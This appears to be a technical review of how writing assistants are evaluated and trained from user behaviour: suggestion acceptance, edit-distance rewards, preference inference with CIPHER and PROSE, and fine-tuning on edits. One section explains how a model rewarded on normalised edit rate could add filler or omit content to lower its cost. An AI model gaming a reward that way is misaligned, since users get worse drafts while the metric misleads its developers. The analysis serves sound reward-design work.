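Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, had people copy text on a mobile keyboard with suggestions always present, never present, or present only above a probability threshold. The more readily suggestions appeared, the fewer keyboard actions people needed and the better they liked the keyboard, but the slower they typed on average. Ranking the keyboards by keystrokes saved would therefore have put them in the wrong order for speed. Suggestions may be particularly distracting on phones. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) points out that people typing on a phone already divide their attention between the keyboard and the text, and a list of suggestions gives them a third place to look.

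Chitnis and colleagues built the reading cost into a reward. For a suggestion of L characters, the reward is:

- L × (1 − α) − β if the user accepts it
- −L × α − β if the user ignores it
- 0 if the tool shows nothing

Here α is the time to read a character and β is the time to move the eyes, each divided by the time to write a character. Unlike a flat reward for acceptance, this reward grows with the amount of typing saved and includes a penalty for reading even when the user accepts.

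The team wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could beat a fixed confidence threshold by learning when to wait. Suppose a user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". A tool that considers only the current moment may guess, while one that plans ahead may wait for the next letter, which would show which word the user wants. In the team's simplified analysis, with their estimate of β, planning ahead changes the decision in this example only if reading a character takes between about 30% and 44% as long as writing it. The team estimated 8%, assuming a slow form of input in which a device reads handwriting from electrical signals in the muscles, at 521 ms per character.

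The experimental results were consistent with the analysis. With a simulated user who made no typing errors and accepted every correct suggestion, the best learned policy received an average reward of 9.37, compared with 9.27 for a fixed threshold of 0.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Another learning method, PPO, saved the most characters but received less reward because it also showed more wrong suggestions.

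The team then measured how much reading suggestions slowed typing on a real keyboard. Nine people typed 42 given sentences with and without suggestions, and the team compared how long they took to press the same key at the same point in the text. A correct suggestion delayed the next key press by about 9 ms and a wrong one by about 50 ms, and longer suggestions caused no more delay than short ones. Because the delays were so short, the best threshold for speed was zero, which means always showing the top suggestion.

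The delays are much shorter than the 4.3 seconds in Buschek's pilot, probably because the tasks were different. A person copying a sentence only has to notice whether a suggestion matches the text, while someone composing an email has to decide whether she agrees with it. The 50 ms figure is probably a poor guide to phrase suggestions in real emails.

Chitnis and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop optimising for typing speed alone and look at whether people enjoy using the tool. They also cite Quinn and Zhai to support the claim that users don't prefer constant suggestions, but people in that experiment preferred the keyboards that made suggestions more readily. Still, users clearly care about more than speed. In Buschek's pilot, 12 of the 30 people said the suggestions gave them ideas about what to write, and one mentioned saving time. In the main study, 156 people wrote emails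 with zero, one, three or six suggestions at a time. Showing several made writing less efficient but helped people find ideas, and non-native speakers benefited more than native speakers from the extra suggestions.

### Logs of whole writing sessions

Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) published *CoAuthor*, a dataset that shows what writers did with an idea after accepting it, which a count of acceptances can't show. They paid 63 people from an online work platform to write with GPT-3, an early large language model, and recorded 1,445 sessions, of which 830 were for stories and 615 for argumentative essays. The log has 13 types of event, including insertions, deletions, cursor movements and requests for suggestions. Each entry has a timestamp and a snapshot of the editor, so anyone can replay a session. One later study, *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), uses the same logs.

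Writers pressed Tab to request suggestions and received five at a time. They accepted one 72.3% of the time, far above the rates reported for code completion tools. Much of the difference comes from the setting, since the writers had asked for help, had five options, and were following instructions that required them to collaborate with the system. Dividing accepted suggestions by all suggestions shown would give about 14%, because a writer could take at most one from each set of five. In Buschek's pilot, where the list appeared automatically when the user paused, people accepted a suggestion from 455 of 3,042 lists, or 15%. Buschek's team used an older and weaker model, GPT-2, which probably explains part of the gap between 15% and 72.3%.

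The writers wrote 72.6% of the words in the finished texts themselves, so the model's share was smaller than one might expect from the acceptance rate. They also accepted suggestions that needed fixing. One kept a sentence in which GPT-3 had misspelled "imminent" and then corrected the word.

Acceptance counts miss some of the model's influence on what people write next. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, such as a character or a place, and writers later reused 20% of those names. Lee and colleagues note that even a dismissed suggestion can inspire a writer, and an acceptance count would record that suggestion as a failure.

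How much people worked with the model depended more on the writer than on the topic. One writer averaged about 0.45 and another less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 (only the writer or only the model wrote) to 1 (both took equal numbers of turns). Jiang and colleagues found similar differences in programmers' habits. If a company compares two writing models on different groups of people, the differences it finds may therefore come mostly from the people.

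### Writing suggestions in 2025 and 2026

Gmail still offers Smart Compose, which Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* lists as on by default in five languages, with personalised suggestions also on by default. But Microsoft began turning off text prediction in July 2025 for everyone using the new Outlook for Windows or Outlook on the web, including people who had it on, to "reduce unintended suggestions", according to its *Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook* (2025). On phones, the change applied only to new users.

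Microsoft's *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook* reports that predictions are now also off by default in Word and the remaining versions of Outlook, and mentions "unwanted interruptions" for people who prefer to write without them. An Office Watch article of the same name dates this second change to September 2026 and reports that Microsoft cited customer feedback that people generally prefer to type their own text.

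Changing the default also changes what the acceptance rate measures. Suppose a fifth of users like predictions and accept 30% of them, the rest accept 5%, and everyone sees the same number of predictions. The overall rate is 10%. If Microsoft turns the feature off by default and only the people who like it turn it back on, the rate triples to 30% with no change to the model.

Both companies now put more emphasis on tools that write or revise longer passages. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced that Help Me Write, which drafts whole emails, was becoming free for everyone, starting with users in the United States. Microsoft (2026) lets its Copilot assistant make complex edits in Word as tracked changes. Users can accept or reject these changes one at a time, which could produce separate feedback on each part of a revision.

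Since July 2026, Gmail users have also been able to revise a draft by typing their own instructions, and they can undo the result (Google, *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail*, 2026). Before that, they had to choose from preset options such as Shorten or Formalize. A request to add a missing deadline identifies what was wrong with the draft, which a log of accepted and ignored phrases can't show.

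## Measuring how much a user changed

When a user edits a draft, the log contains the original and the edited version. To compare models or train on the edits, a company has to turn each pair of texts into a number. The standard choice is the Levenshtein distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965. It is the basic form of edit distance, in which every insertion, deletion or substitution counts as 1.

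### Computing the distance

Suppose an assistant drafts "see you on Monday" and the user changes it to "see you Tuesday". Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the edited version. If one side is empty, the distance is the number of words on the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise D(i, j) is the smallest of these:

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes word i of the draft
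- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts word j of the edited version
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two words differ, which keeps or substitutes a word

A program fills in a table from the top left, using only cells it has already computed.

| | (nothing) | see | you | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| see | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| you | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Monday | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

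The bottom-right cell contains the distance, 2, which counts deleting "on" and replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday". The calculation uses only the original and final texts, so the distance is still 2 if the user tried three other days before settling on Tuesday.

### Choices that change the number

That edit changes 2 of the draft's 4 words, or 50%. In characters, the distance is 6 out of 17, or 35%. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) count the model's tokens instead. A common word is usually one token and an unusual surname may be several, so correcting a surname can count as a larger edit than correcting a day of the week.

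Dividing the edit distance by the length of the draft makes long and short drafts comparable, but the result can exceed 1, so it isn't a true percentage. If the draft is "Thanks" and the user changes it to "Thanks for sending this over", the distance is 4 words and the normalised distance is 4 / 1, or 400%. Dividing by the length of the longer text keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Levenshtein distance also has no operation for moving text. If a user swaps two 50-word paragraphs with one cut and paste, the distance can be as high as 100 words. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defined TER, a machine translation measure that counts moving a block of any length over any distance as one edit. In the paper's example, a system wrote "this week the Saudis denied information", while the reference translation has "Saudi Arabia denied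 this week information". The system also left out "American" later in the sentence. TER counts one move, two substitutions and one insertion, or 4 edits for a 13-word reference (31%). Without the move operation, the distance would be 6.

For code, the main choice is between comparing text and comparing syntax trees, the nested structures that a compiler builds from source code. Suppose a developer wraps ten accepted lines in an `if` statement and indents them. A line-by-line diff shows ten lines removed and eleven added. A tree comparison that recognises moves can treat this as one new node with the old statements under it. Most reformatting also leaves the tree unchanged, but a program can only build a tree from code that parses, and half-finished code often doesn't.

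### From distance to reward

An edit distance is a cost, so the simplest reward is its negative. The same draft may get different edits from different people, or from one person on different days. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, therefore define the edit cost of a draft as an average over the edits it might receive. For a draft y in context x, with y′ as the edited version:

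c(x, y) = E[ distance(y, y′) ]

The reward is −c(x, y), or −c(x, y) / length(y) if the trainer normalises by draft length. Suppose three users receive the same 100-word draft and change 0, 10 and 50 words. Then c(x, y) is the average, 20 words, and the normalised reward is −0.20. In a real log, usually only one person edits each draft, so algorithms that minimise c(x, y) have to estimate this average from similar cases.

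Very different drafts can also have the same average. If every user changes 20% of one draft, while four out of five users keep another unchanged and the rest replace every word, the average change is 20% for both.

Normalising by length lets the model reduce the measured change without improving the draft. Suppose users change 20 words of a 100-word draft. If the model adds 100 words of polite filler that users leave in place, they still change 20 words, but out of 200, so the measured change falls from 20% to 10%.

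Filler can lower the edit rate even if users delete some of it. If the model adds P words and users delete a fraction d of them, the rate becomes (20 + dP) / (100 + P), which is below 20% whenever d is below 0.2. Padding therefore lowers the rate as long as users delete a smaller share of it than they edit in the rest of the draft.

Snover and colleagues had a similar worry about their human editors. They divided the number of edits by the average length of independent reference translations, leaving out the editor's own version because "crafty annotators" could have lowered their scores by making it longer. A writing assistant rarely has an independent reference, but a company could divide by a length that the model doesn't control, such as the typical length of the user's past emails.

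Gao and colleagues add up the raw distances, which removes the reward for padding. But raw distance favours drafts that leave things out. If a 50-word draft omits half of what a user wanted to say and she sends it unedited, the distance is zero.

### Small edits that matter

Suppose an assistant drafts "The patient has no allergies to penicillin" and a doctor deletes "no". The edit distance is one word out of seven, but the meaning is reversed. Now suppose the draft is "The patient has asthma, takes salbutamol and has no allergies to penicillin", and the doctor turns it into three bullets, "Asthma", "Takes salbutamol" and "No penicillin allergy". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the edit distance is eight words out of twelve, but the facts are the same.

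A model trained on this cost would gain eight times as much from learning to write bullets as from getting the allergy right. The doctor may want bullets, and Gao and colleagues use a preference for bullet points as an example of something worth learning. The problem is that the relative weight of the two edits depends on how many words each one changes.

### When the user changes nothing

When a user makes no edits, Gao and colleagues treat the edited version as identical to the draft, so the measured change is zero. This is reasonable in their experiments because GPT-4 simulates the user and checks every draft against a stated preference before deciding whether to edit. But a real user may leave a draft unedited because it is perfect, because she sent it without reading it, or because she gave up and wrote the email herself.

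The third case can distort an average badly. Suppose users edit 50 drafts by 20% each and abandon another 50.

| How the company counts abandoned drafts | Average edit cost |
|---|---|
| As unedited | 10% |
| Leaves them out | 20% |
| As completely rewritten | 60% |

A company can catch many of these cases by logging whether the user sent or saved the draft. Recording how long the user took to send it also helps identify unread drafts. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 50 seconds for a 200-word email, so if she sends it after five seconds, she hasn't read all of it. A longer delay is only weak evidence that she read it, since she may have been looking at something else.

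Edit distance leaves out the time a user spends checking text, so a careful reader who changes nothing scores zero despite having done some work. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors as they corrected 5,789 sentences, each in its original form and in the versions produced by two grammar tools. Deciding whether a sentence needed correction was among the largest influences on editing time, along with paraphrasing and changing punctuation.

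### What researchers learned from machine translation

Translators were correcting machine output long before office workers edited chatbot drafts. *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations* (Koponen, 2012) divides the effort of correction into three kinds, which Krings proposed in 2001. Temporal effort is the time taken, technical effort is the keystrokes and cut-and-paste operations, and cognitive effort is finding the errors and working out how to fix them. Edit distance estimates only technical effort. *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort* cites research showing that the three kinds correlate only weakly.

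Snover and colleagues turned post-editing into a quality score called human-targeted TER (HTER). An editor corrects a machine translation until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the score is the TER between the machine's version and the corrected one. They tried it on 100 sentences that two systems had translated from Arabic. The average edit rate was 49.6% against four existing reference translations and 33.5% against the corrected versions, so about a third of the apparent errors were acceptable differences in wording. HTER's correlation with human ratings was 0.63, higher than the 0.48 correlation between two sets of human ratings.

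The team had coached its editors to make as few edits as possible. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) criticised this in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* and repeated the test on nine language pairs without coaching. The correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.78. But even these editors were instructed to change as little as possible. Users of a writing assistant get no such instruction, and may rewrite a good sentence because they would have put it differently.

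The number also depends on who does the editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), HTER averaged 8.0 for people from the translation field and over 10 points more for experts in language technology. One explanation in the paper is that translators know and follow the guidelines for post-editing.

*Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) comes closer to the assistant's situation, because its annotators edited translations until they were content with them. The more they changed a translation, the lower they rated the original, and the researchers' choice of distance measure made little difference. So distance partly reflects how good people think a text is. It is a less reliable measure of effort, and the choice of distance measure matters more for that purpose. The table gives correlations with editing time from *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts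 via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) and *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

| What people edited | Levenshtein | Compression distance | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to accounting questions (Devatine and Abraham) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Machine translations, five translators (Devatine and Abraham) | 0.55–0.73 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.26–0.38 |
| GPT-3 suggestions in the CoAuthor logs (Fang and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.58 | not tested |

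Compression distance counts how many new pieces a compression program needs to describe the edited version once it has seen the draft. A moved paragraph adds few pieces, because the program can copy it whole. On the accounting answers, the editors could also paste from an expert's text. When Devatine and Abraham let the program copy from that text too, the correlation between compression distance and editing time rose to 0.81. They compare this with 0.59 for Levenshtein, but adding the expert's text made Levenshtein worse, so its 0.68 without that text is the fairer comparison. Compression has no advantage in the other two rows. The translators' software didn't support moving blocks, and the CoAuthor suggestions were probably too short for such moves to matter.

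TER may do badly here mainly because it is a rate, and a long text takes longer to edit than a short one with the same TER. Among the five translators, Levenshtein distance correlated much more strongly with keystrokes (0.82 to 0.91) than with time. It measures typing fairly well, but much of the editing time is spent on things other than typing.

Koponen studied sentences where edit distance and perceived effort disagreed. In 37 of them, professional translators thought at least half of the text needed changing, but the editors then changed little. These sentences averaged 40 words and punctuation marks, compared with 19 in sentences that had similar TER scores but looked easy. They also had more words to move. Where editors changed more than the translators had expected, many of the edits only altered a word's ending. In *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, Koponen, Aziz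 and colleagues suggest using time to capture some of the mental work that HTER misses. Others have tried measuring pauses, tracking eye movements and asking people to think aloud, according to *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*.

*Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (do Carmo and Kanojia, 2024) points out that beliefs about how well edit distance reflects effort influence translators' rates. A translator can spend five minutes finding one wrong word, and correcting it produces only a small edit distance.

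### Weighting and splitting edits

Fang and colleagues propose a knowledge-aware editing distance, in which a language model assesses each change and gives more weight to factual corrections and semantic rewrites than to surface edits. Correcting a temperature from 273 K to 298 K changes only two characters, but the writer may have to check the laboratory records first. Replacing "state-of-the-art" with "competitive" is also a small edit, but it considerably weakens a scientific claim. On the CoAuthor logs, their measure correlated with editing time at 0.69, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance. However, the team was testing its own measure, and more than half of the variation in editing time remains unexplained (0.69² is about 0.48).

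Editing time is also still a measure of effort, which is a poor guide to how much harm an error could have done. If a draft note says "no penicillin allergy", a doctor who knows that her patient is allergic can delete "no" in a second. To weight that edit properly in a reward, a company would need to estimate the harm the error could have done.

Another possibility is to split the diff into edits that each serve one purpose. Translation research has a related idea, the post-edit action, which Koponen credits to Blain and colleagues. If an editor makes a noun plural, the words that agree with it have to change too, and all of these changes count as one post-edit action.

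Take the draft "Dear Ms Hall, the engineer has sent her report. The review is on Monday." The user changes it to "Hi Anna, the engineers have sent their report. The review is on Tuesday." The word distance is 7 out of 14, and the edit has three purposes:

| Purpose | Words |
|---|---|
| Make the greeting less formal | 3 |
| Say that there was more than one engineer | 3 |
| Correct the day | 1 |

Once the edit is split by purpose, a trainer can give the corrected day more weight than the new greeting, or apply the greeting only to this user's emails to Anna. An ordinary diff can't make this split, because it groups changes by where they occur in the text. Someone, or more probably another language model, has to infer the purpose of each change and may get it wrong. The new greeting could mean that the user prefers a casual tone, or that the assistant had addressed the email to the wrong person.

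## Inferring a user's preferences from their edits

If a language model can work out why a user made an edit, an assistant can add the reason to the prompt for later drafts. The assistant keeps a short description of each user's preferences, such as "informal, brief, no closing", and updates it without changing the model's weights.

Gao and colleagues developed a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm called CIPHER for inferring a user's preferences from their edits. They assume that each user has latent preferences, or unstated wishes about style or content, that shape their edits. They do not retrain the model, because training a separate version of GPT-4 for each of millions of users would be very expensive, and a retrained version might not keep the behaviour that the original showed in safety tests.

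### How CIPHER works

PRELUDE divides a user's work into rounds. In each round, the user supplies a context, such as notes for an email, and the assistant infers a preference from earlier rounds and writes a draft, which the user then edits. The aim is to minimize the total edit distance between the drafts and the user's edited versions over all rounds. The assistant can learn from every draft the user edits, so there is no separate training phase.

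CIPHER carries out each round as follows:

1. It converts the new context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text, and finds the k stored contexts with the most similar vectors. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
2. It looks up the descriptions stored with those contexts. If there are several, a language model combines them into one short phrase.
3. It adds the phrase to the prompt, and the model writes the draft.
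4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit distance is above a set tolerance, the model compares the draft with the edited version and describes the preference behind the changes. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. Asking the model to explain a tiny edit would wrongly produce the answer that the user has no preferences.
6. It stores the description with the context's vector.

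Suppose Maya uses an email assistant that runs CIPHER with k = 1.

| Round | Maya's notes | Description in the prompt | What Maya does | Description stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell a colleague that a meeting has moved | None | Cuts the pleasantries and the closing | Informal, short, no closing |
| 2 | Tell a client that a delivery is late | Informal, short, no closing | Adds a formal greeting, an apology and a closing | Formal, apologetic, full closing |
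| 3 | Ask a colleague to review a document | Informal, short, no closing | Changes one word | Informal, short, no closing |

The second draft is too casual because CIPHER has stored only the email to her colleague. By the third round, it has stored two emails. If the new notes have a similarity of 0.8 to the first email and 0.3 to the second, CIPHER with k = 1 uses only the description from the first. With k = 5, it would retrieve both descriptions, and the model would have to combine "informal" with "formal".

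The third round also adds a second copy of the informal description to the store. The same thing would have happened if Maya had sent the draft without reading it.

### Results with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, for 200 rounds each. The documents came from five sources and the email notes from four, and the user had a different hidden preference for each source. For example, the user wanted Wikipedia pages summarised in brief bullet points and news articles summarised as playful stories for young children. The assistant was not told which source a document came from.

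GPT-4 simulated the user, checking whether each draft satisfied the hidden preference before deciding whether to edit it. Without that check, it edited even drafts that already satisfied the preference.

The table gives the total edit cost and the total number of input and output tokens for the assistant's model, averaged over three runs. The CIPHER row is for k = 5 with MPNet, one of two models used to turn contexts into vectors.

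| Method | Edit cost, summaries | Edit cost, emails | Tokens used, summaries | Tokens used, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 | 150,000 | 165,000 |
| One description inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 | 889,000 | 863,000 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 | 800,000 | 1,212,000 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 | 300,000 | 209,000 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 | 167,000 | 162,000 |

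CIPHER reduced the average edit from 241 tokens to 165 for a summary and from 156 to 50 for an email. Those reductions are 37% and 72% of what knowing the user's true preferences would have achieved. Using a single description for all documents did worse than no learning on summaries, probably because a draft written to a strong preference meant for another kind of document takes more editing to fix than a neutral one. Another baseline, which inferred one description from the first five rounds and then stopped learning, did even worse on summaries, with a total edit distance of 65,218 tokens.

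Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER reduced user editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, but no single version achieved both. The version that achieved 73% used BERT instead of MPNet, and it reduced editing of summaries by only 26%. Gao and colleagues also describe the extra token use as small. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER used 27% more tokens for emails but twice as many for summaries.

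Accuracy was the share of rounds in which the inferred description was closer to the true preference for that source than to the preference for any other source. CIPHER scored 48% on summaries and 47% on emails, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. This test is fairly lenient, since a description can be closest to the right preference and still miss most of it. In the summaries, the model often missed "second-person narrative" or "brief", and the step that combined descriptions tended to make them more general.

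It isn't clear that CIPHER's large gain on emails comes from finding similar past emails. Only 25% of the past contexts it retrieved for emails came from the right source, which is no better than picking at random from four sources. For summaries, 76% did. If retrieval for emails were random, the descriptions would match the right source only about 25% of the time, but the actual figure was 47%. Either retrieval picks wrong sources in some systematic way or one of the figures is mistaken.

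### Several explanations for one edit

Suppose Maya cuts a 150-word email draft to 60 words by deleting a paragraph of background. She may want short emails, or this recipient may already know the background, or the paragraph may have contained a mistake. Each explanation fits the edit, but the best next draft depends on which one is true.

CIPHER prompts the model to describe the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting" in a short phrase, and to name only preferences that are widely used. The model will therefore probably answer "concise", whatever Maya's reason was. If she then writes to a new client who needs the background, the assistant may leave it out.

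Factual corrections raise the same problem. A changed date is probably too small an edit to exceed CIPHER's tolerance, but if Maya rewrites a paragraph because the assistant misunderstood a contract, CIPHER will try to infer a style preference from the rewrite. Gao and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their simulated user edited only to satisfy a style preference.

Later feedback can help distinguish the three explanations. Suppose they are equally likely at first, and Maya then receives another long draft, for a different colleague and with correct background, and sends it unchanged. If the chance of her doing so is 20% when she wants short emails and 80% under either of the other explanations, the probability that she wants short emails falls from 33% to 11% (0.2 / 1.8). CIPHER can't make this comparison because it stores one explanation per edit and never checks it against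 other edits. Also, once "concise" is in the prompt, the assistant stops writing long drafts, so Maya can't show that she would have accepted one.

Another remedy is to show the user the inferred rule. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot-design tool that turns feedback into written rules. When a user rewrites a reply, the model describes how the two versions differ, then proposes a rule, which the user can edit. The rule can include a condition, such as asking about the user's interests before offering an itinerary. In Maya's case, a condition could apply the preference for short emails only when she writes to colleagues who know the project.

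Fourteen professionals created 95 rules with the tool, but only 13 came from rewrites, compared with 40 from praise and 28 from criticism. They found rewriting cumbersome and preferred to describe what they liked or disliked. This matters less for a writing assistant, where the user has to fix the draft anyway, but asking her to check a rule after each edit would use some of the time the assistant is supposed to save.

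Preferences also change. Suppose CIPHER has stored 50 formal emails to clients when Maya decides to be less formal. It retrieves contexts by similarity and ignores their dates, so if all client emails are about equally similar, formal descriptions will outnumber informal ones until she has written about 50 more. Giving recent edits more weight would help the assistant adapt faster, but would also make it overreact to one unusual email. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the preference for each source never changed. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of personal assistants, includes preferences that change. In one example, an assistant handles three errands at once and leaves a cheap flight unbooked, and the user then tells it to take one item at a time. A stated change like this is much easier to detect than one that appears only in edits.

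### Refining and checking the description

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) adds three steps to CIPHER's method. First, the model writes a text from its current description of the user's preferences, compares it with the user's text, revises the description and tries again, up to three times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis" and "write using conditional expressions". Finally, it scores each part against several of the user's texts, from −2 (strongly contradicted) to +2 (strongly confirmed), and drops parts with a low average score.

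The team also changed what the assistant learns from. In their benchmark, PLUME, the simulated user writes her own version from scratch instead of editing a draft, because a draft influences what the user writes, and because the assistant learns nothing more once its drafts are good enough to be left unedited. They also found that edit distance was a poor measure of whether the assistant had understood the user. Its correlation with the accuracy of the inferred preferences was only −0.43 in PRELUDE, partly because two drafts written from the same description can need very different amounts of editing.

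*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) develops PREDICT into a method called PROSE and tests it with four language models. Another model graded how well each text showed the features the user wanted. The scores below rescale those grades so that an assistant with no information about the user scores 0 and one given the user's true preferences scores 100.

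| What the assistant uses | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER | 40 |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 61 |
| PROSE | 73 |
| The user's past texts in the prompt | 84 |
| PROSE and the user's past texts | 88 |

The reported 33% improvement over CIPHER is a difference of 33 points on this scale. About 21 of those points come from better-worded prompts and 12 from refining and checking the description. PREDICT's reported 41% improvement is also a difference in points, from 32 to 73, and about 32 of the 41 come from better prompts.

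An edit can have several explanations, and the obvious way to choose among them is to check descriptions of the user's preferences against several texts. In PROSE, this check added only 1.7 points, which may understate its value. The parts it removed from the descriptions rarely contradicted what the user wanted, so removing them changed the resulting texts little. PLUME's simulated user also doesn't correct facts or leave out confidential details, and a wrong explanation would do the most harm for those edits.

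Copying the user's past texts into the prompt beat PROSE on average, although PROSE was slightly ahead with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. Past texts worked best for structural preferences, such as writing in the style of a tweet, while descriptions worked best for tone. A description needs about a tenth as many prompt tokens, but learning one takes many tokens, and PROSE used about six times as many as the version of CIPHER with improved prompts. The main argument for written descriptions is therefore that users can read them.

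### Tests with real people

Gao and colleagues ran two small checks on summaries. In the first, seven people compared CIPHER with the method that puts past edits in the prompt, and preferred CIPHER's output in 11 of 15 comparisons. In the second, three people edited 20 texts from CIPHER and from an assistant that knew the true preference. Their edits came to 211 tokens for CIPHER and 98 for the other assistant. In the PROSE study, 16 people chose the output of PROSE combined with past texts over CIPHER's 92% of the time. All of these people judged or edited texts written for preferences that the researchers had chosen, and in Gao's checks the instructions stated the preference. The results therefore don't show whether either method can infer preferences from real people's edits.

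Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared an assistant that learned nothing with one that kept a running list of inferred preferences and one that had the last five edits in its prompt. With GPT-4o as the user, both assistants that learned improved after a single edit and then stopped improving.

The researchers then had 30 people revise ten summaries each, for either children or busy managers. The assistant with past edits in its prompt showed no significant improvement. The one with the running list improved, but Gröner and Chiou distrust this result. That group had only eight people, who mostly just cut sentences, and the slower software may have led more careful participants to quit. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method helped.

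That conclusion is stronger than the data support, since a moderate gain could easily go undetected in groups of 8 to 13 people. The researchers also excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The study is still informative about how people's edits differed from those of GPT-4o, the simulated user. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens after GPT-4o edited them and 88 after people did. GPT-4o rephrased the text in a consistent and exaggerated style, which made its preferences easy to infer. People deleted text, and a deletion can have many explanations. Once, the assistant correctly noted that a user had shortened the summary significantly, but later summaries didn't get shorter because the note didn't mention a length.

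Real users may also edit too little to teach an assistant much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people edited AI-written paragraphs until they felt the text reflected their own opinion. Edits were "much rarer and smaller" than the researchers had expected, so they analysed whether people edited at all instead of how much.

### Correcting the description by hand

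If Maya can see that her assistant has stored "always brief", she can change it to "brief with colleagues" in a few seconds. She couldn't do this with a model whose weights had been trained on her edits. This advantage depends on her knowing what she wants. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated preferences about when AI should draft an email with the choices they made. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take to write. Systems based on the stated preferences did worse than systems that ignored them. The study was about when to offer help, and people may know their own style better, but the results are a reason to keep checking a hand-written rule against later edits.

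Some users may also object to the description itself. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that a person may accept what a system has seen about her but not what it has concluded about her. It recommends making each conclusion traceable to the text behind it. CIPHER discards the edit and keeps only the vector and the description, so it would need to store more to allow this.

Some commercial products now adapt to a user's style, though not necessarily by learning rules from edits. Google's *Improvements to Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announced drafts that match the tone and style of the user's previous emails. These emails are closer to PROSE's data than to CIPHER's, although they may include drafts that the user edited and sent. *AI that learns my preferences*, from the email assistant alfred_, advertises that the product "improves from every edit and dismissal" and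 personalises each account without training its models on user data. This is marketing, and it doesn't report how much less users have to edit.

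## Training a model on edited outputs

A company can train the model's weights on users' edits instead of describing each user's preferences in the prompt. This suits preferences that many users share and knowledge that doesn't fit into a short phrase. Misra and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, first mathematically and then with simulated users, in work they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The Chinese technology company Tencent has since trained a code completion model on what its developers eventually wrote.

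### Three signals in one edit

Each record in the log has a context x, the assistant's draft y and the user's edited version y′. Suppose the context is a note that a delivery will be late. The assistant drafts "Unfortunately, your delivery is late. It will come on Friday." and the user changes "Unfortunately" to "Sorry". A trainer can use this record in three ways:

- As a target to imitate: given the note, the model learns to write the edited version.
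- As a preference pair: the model learns that the edited version is better than the draft.
- As a cost: the user changed one word in ten, so the draft gets a cost of 0.1, and the model learns to write drafts with low costs.

Imitation is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With n records, and π(y′ | x) for the probability that the model writes y′ in context x, the trainer maximises:

(1/n) Σ log π(y′ | x)

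The draft doesn't appear in this formula, so the trainer could throw it away.

For the preference pair, Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises:

(1/n) Σ log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

Here π₀ is the original model, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression inside σ measures how much training has raised the probability of the edited version relative to that of the draft. It equals β log 4 if training doubles the first probability and halves the second, but also if the edited version becomes half as likely and the draft one-eighth as likely. DPO can therefore make both texts less likely, and the probability they lose goes to texts that no user has judged.

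The cost takes two steps. The trainer first fits a cost model f, which predicts the edit cost of a draft, by minimising the squared error:

(1/n) Σ (f(x, y) − c)²

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's model to minimise the average, over new drafts y that it writes itself, of:

f̄(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

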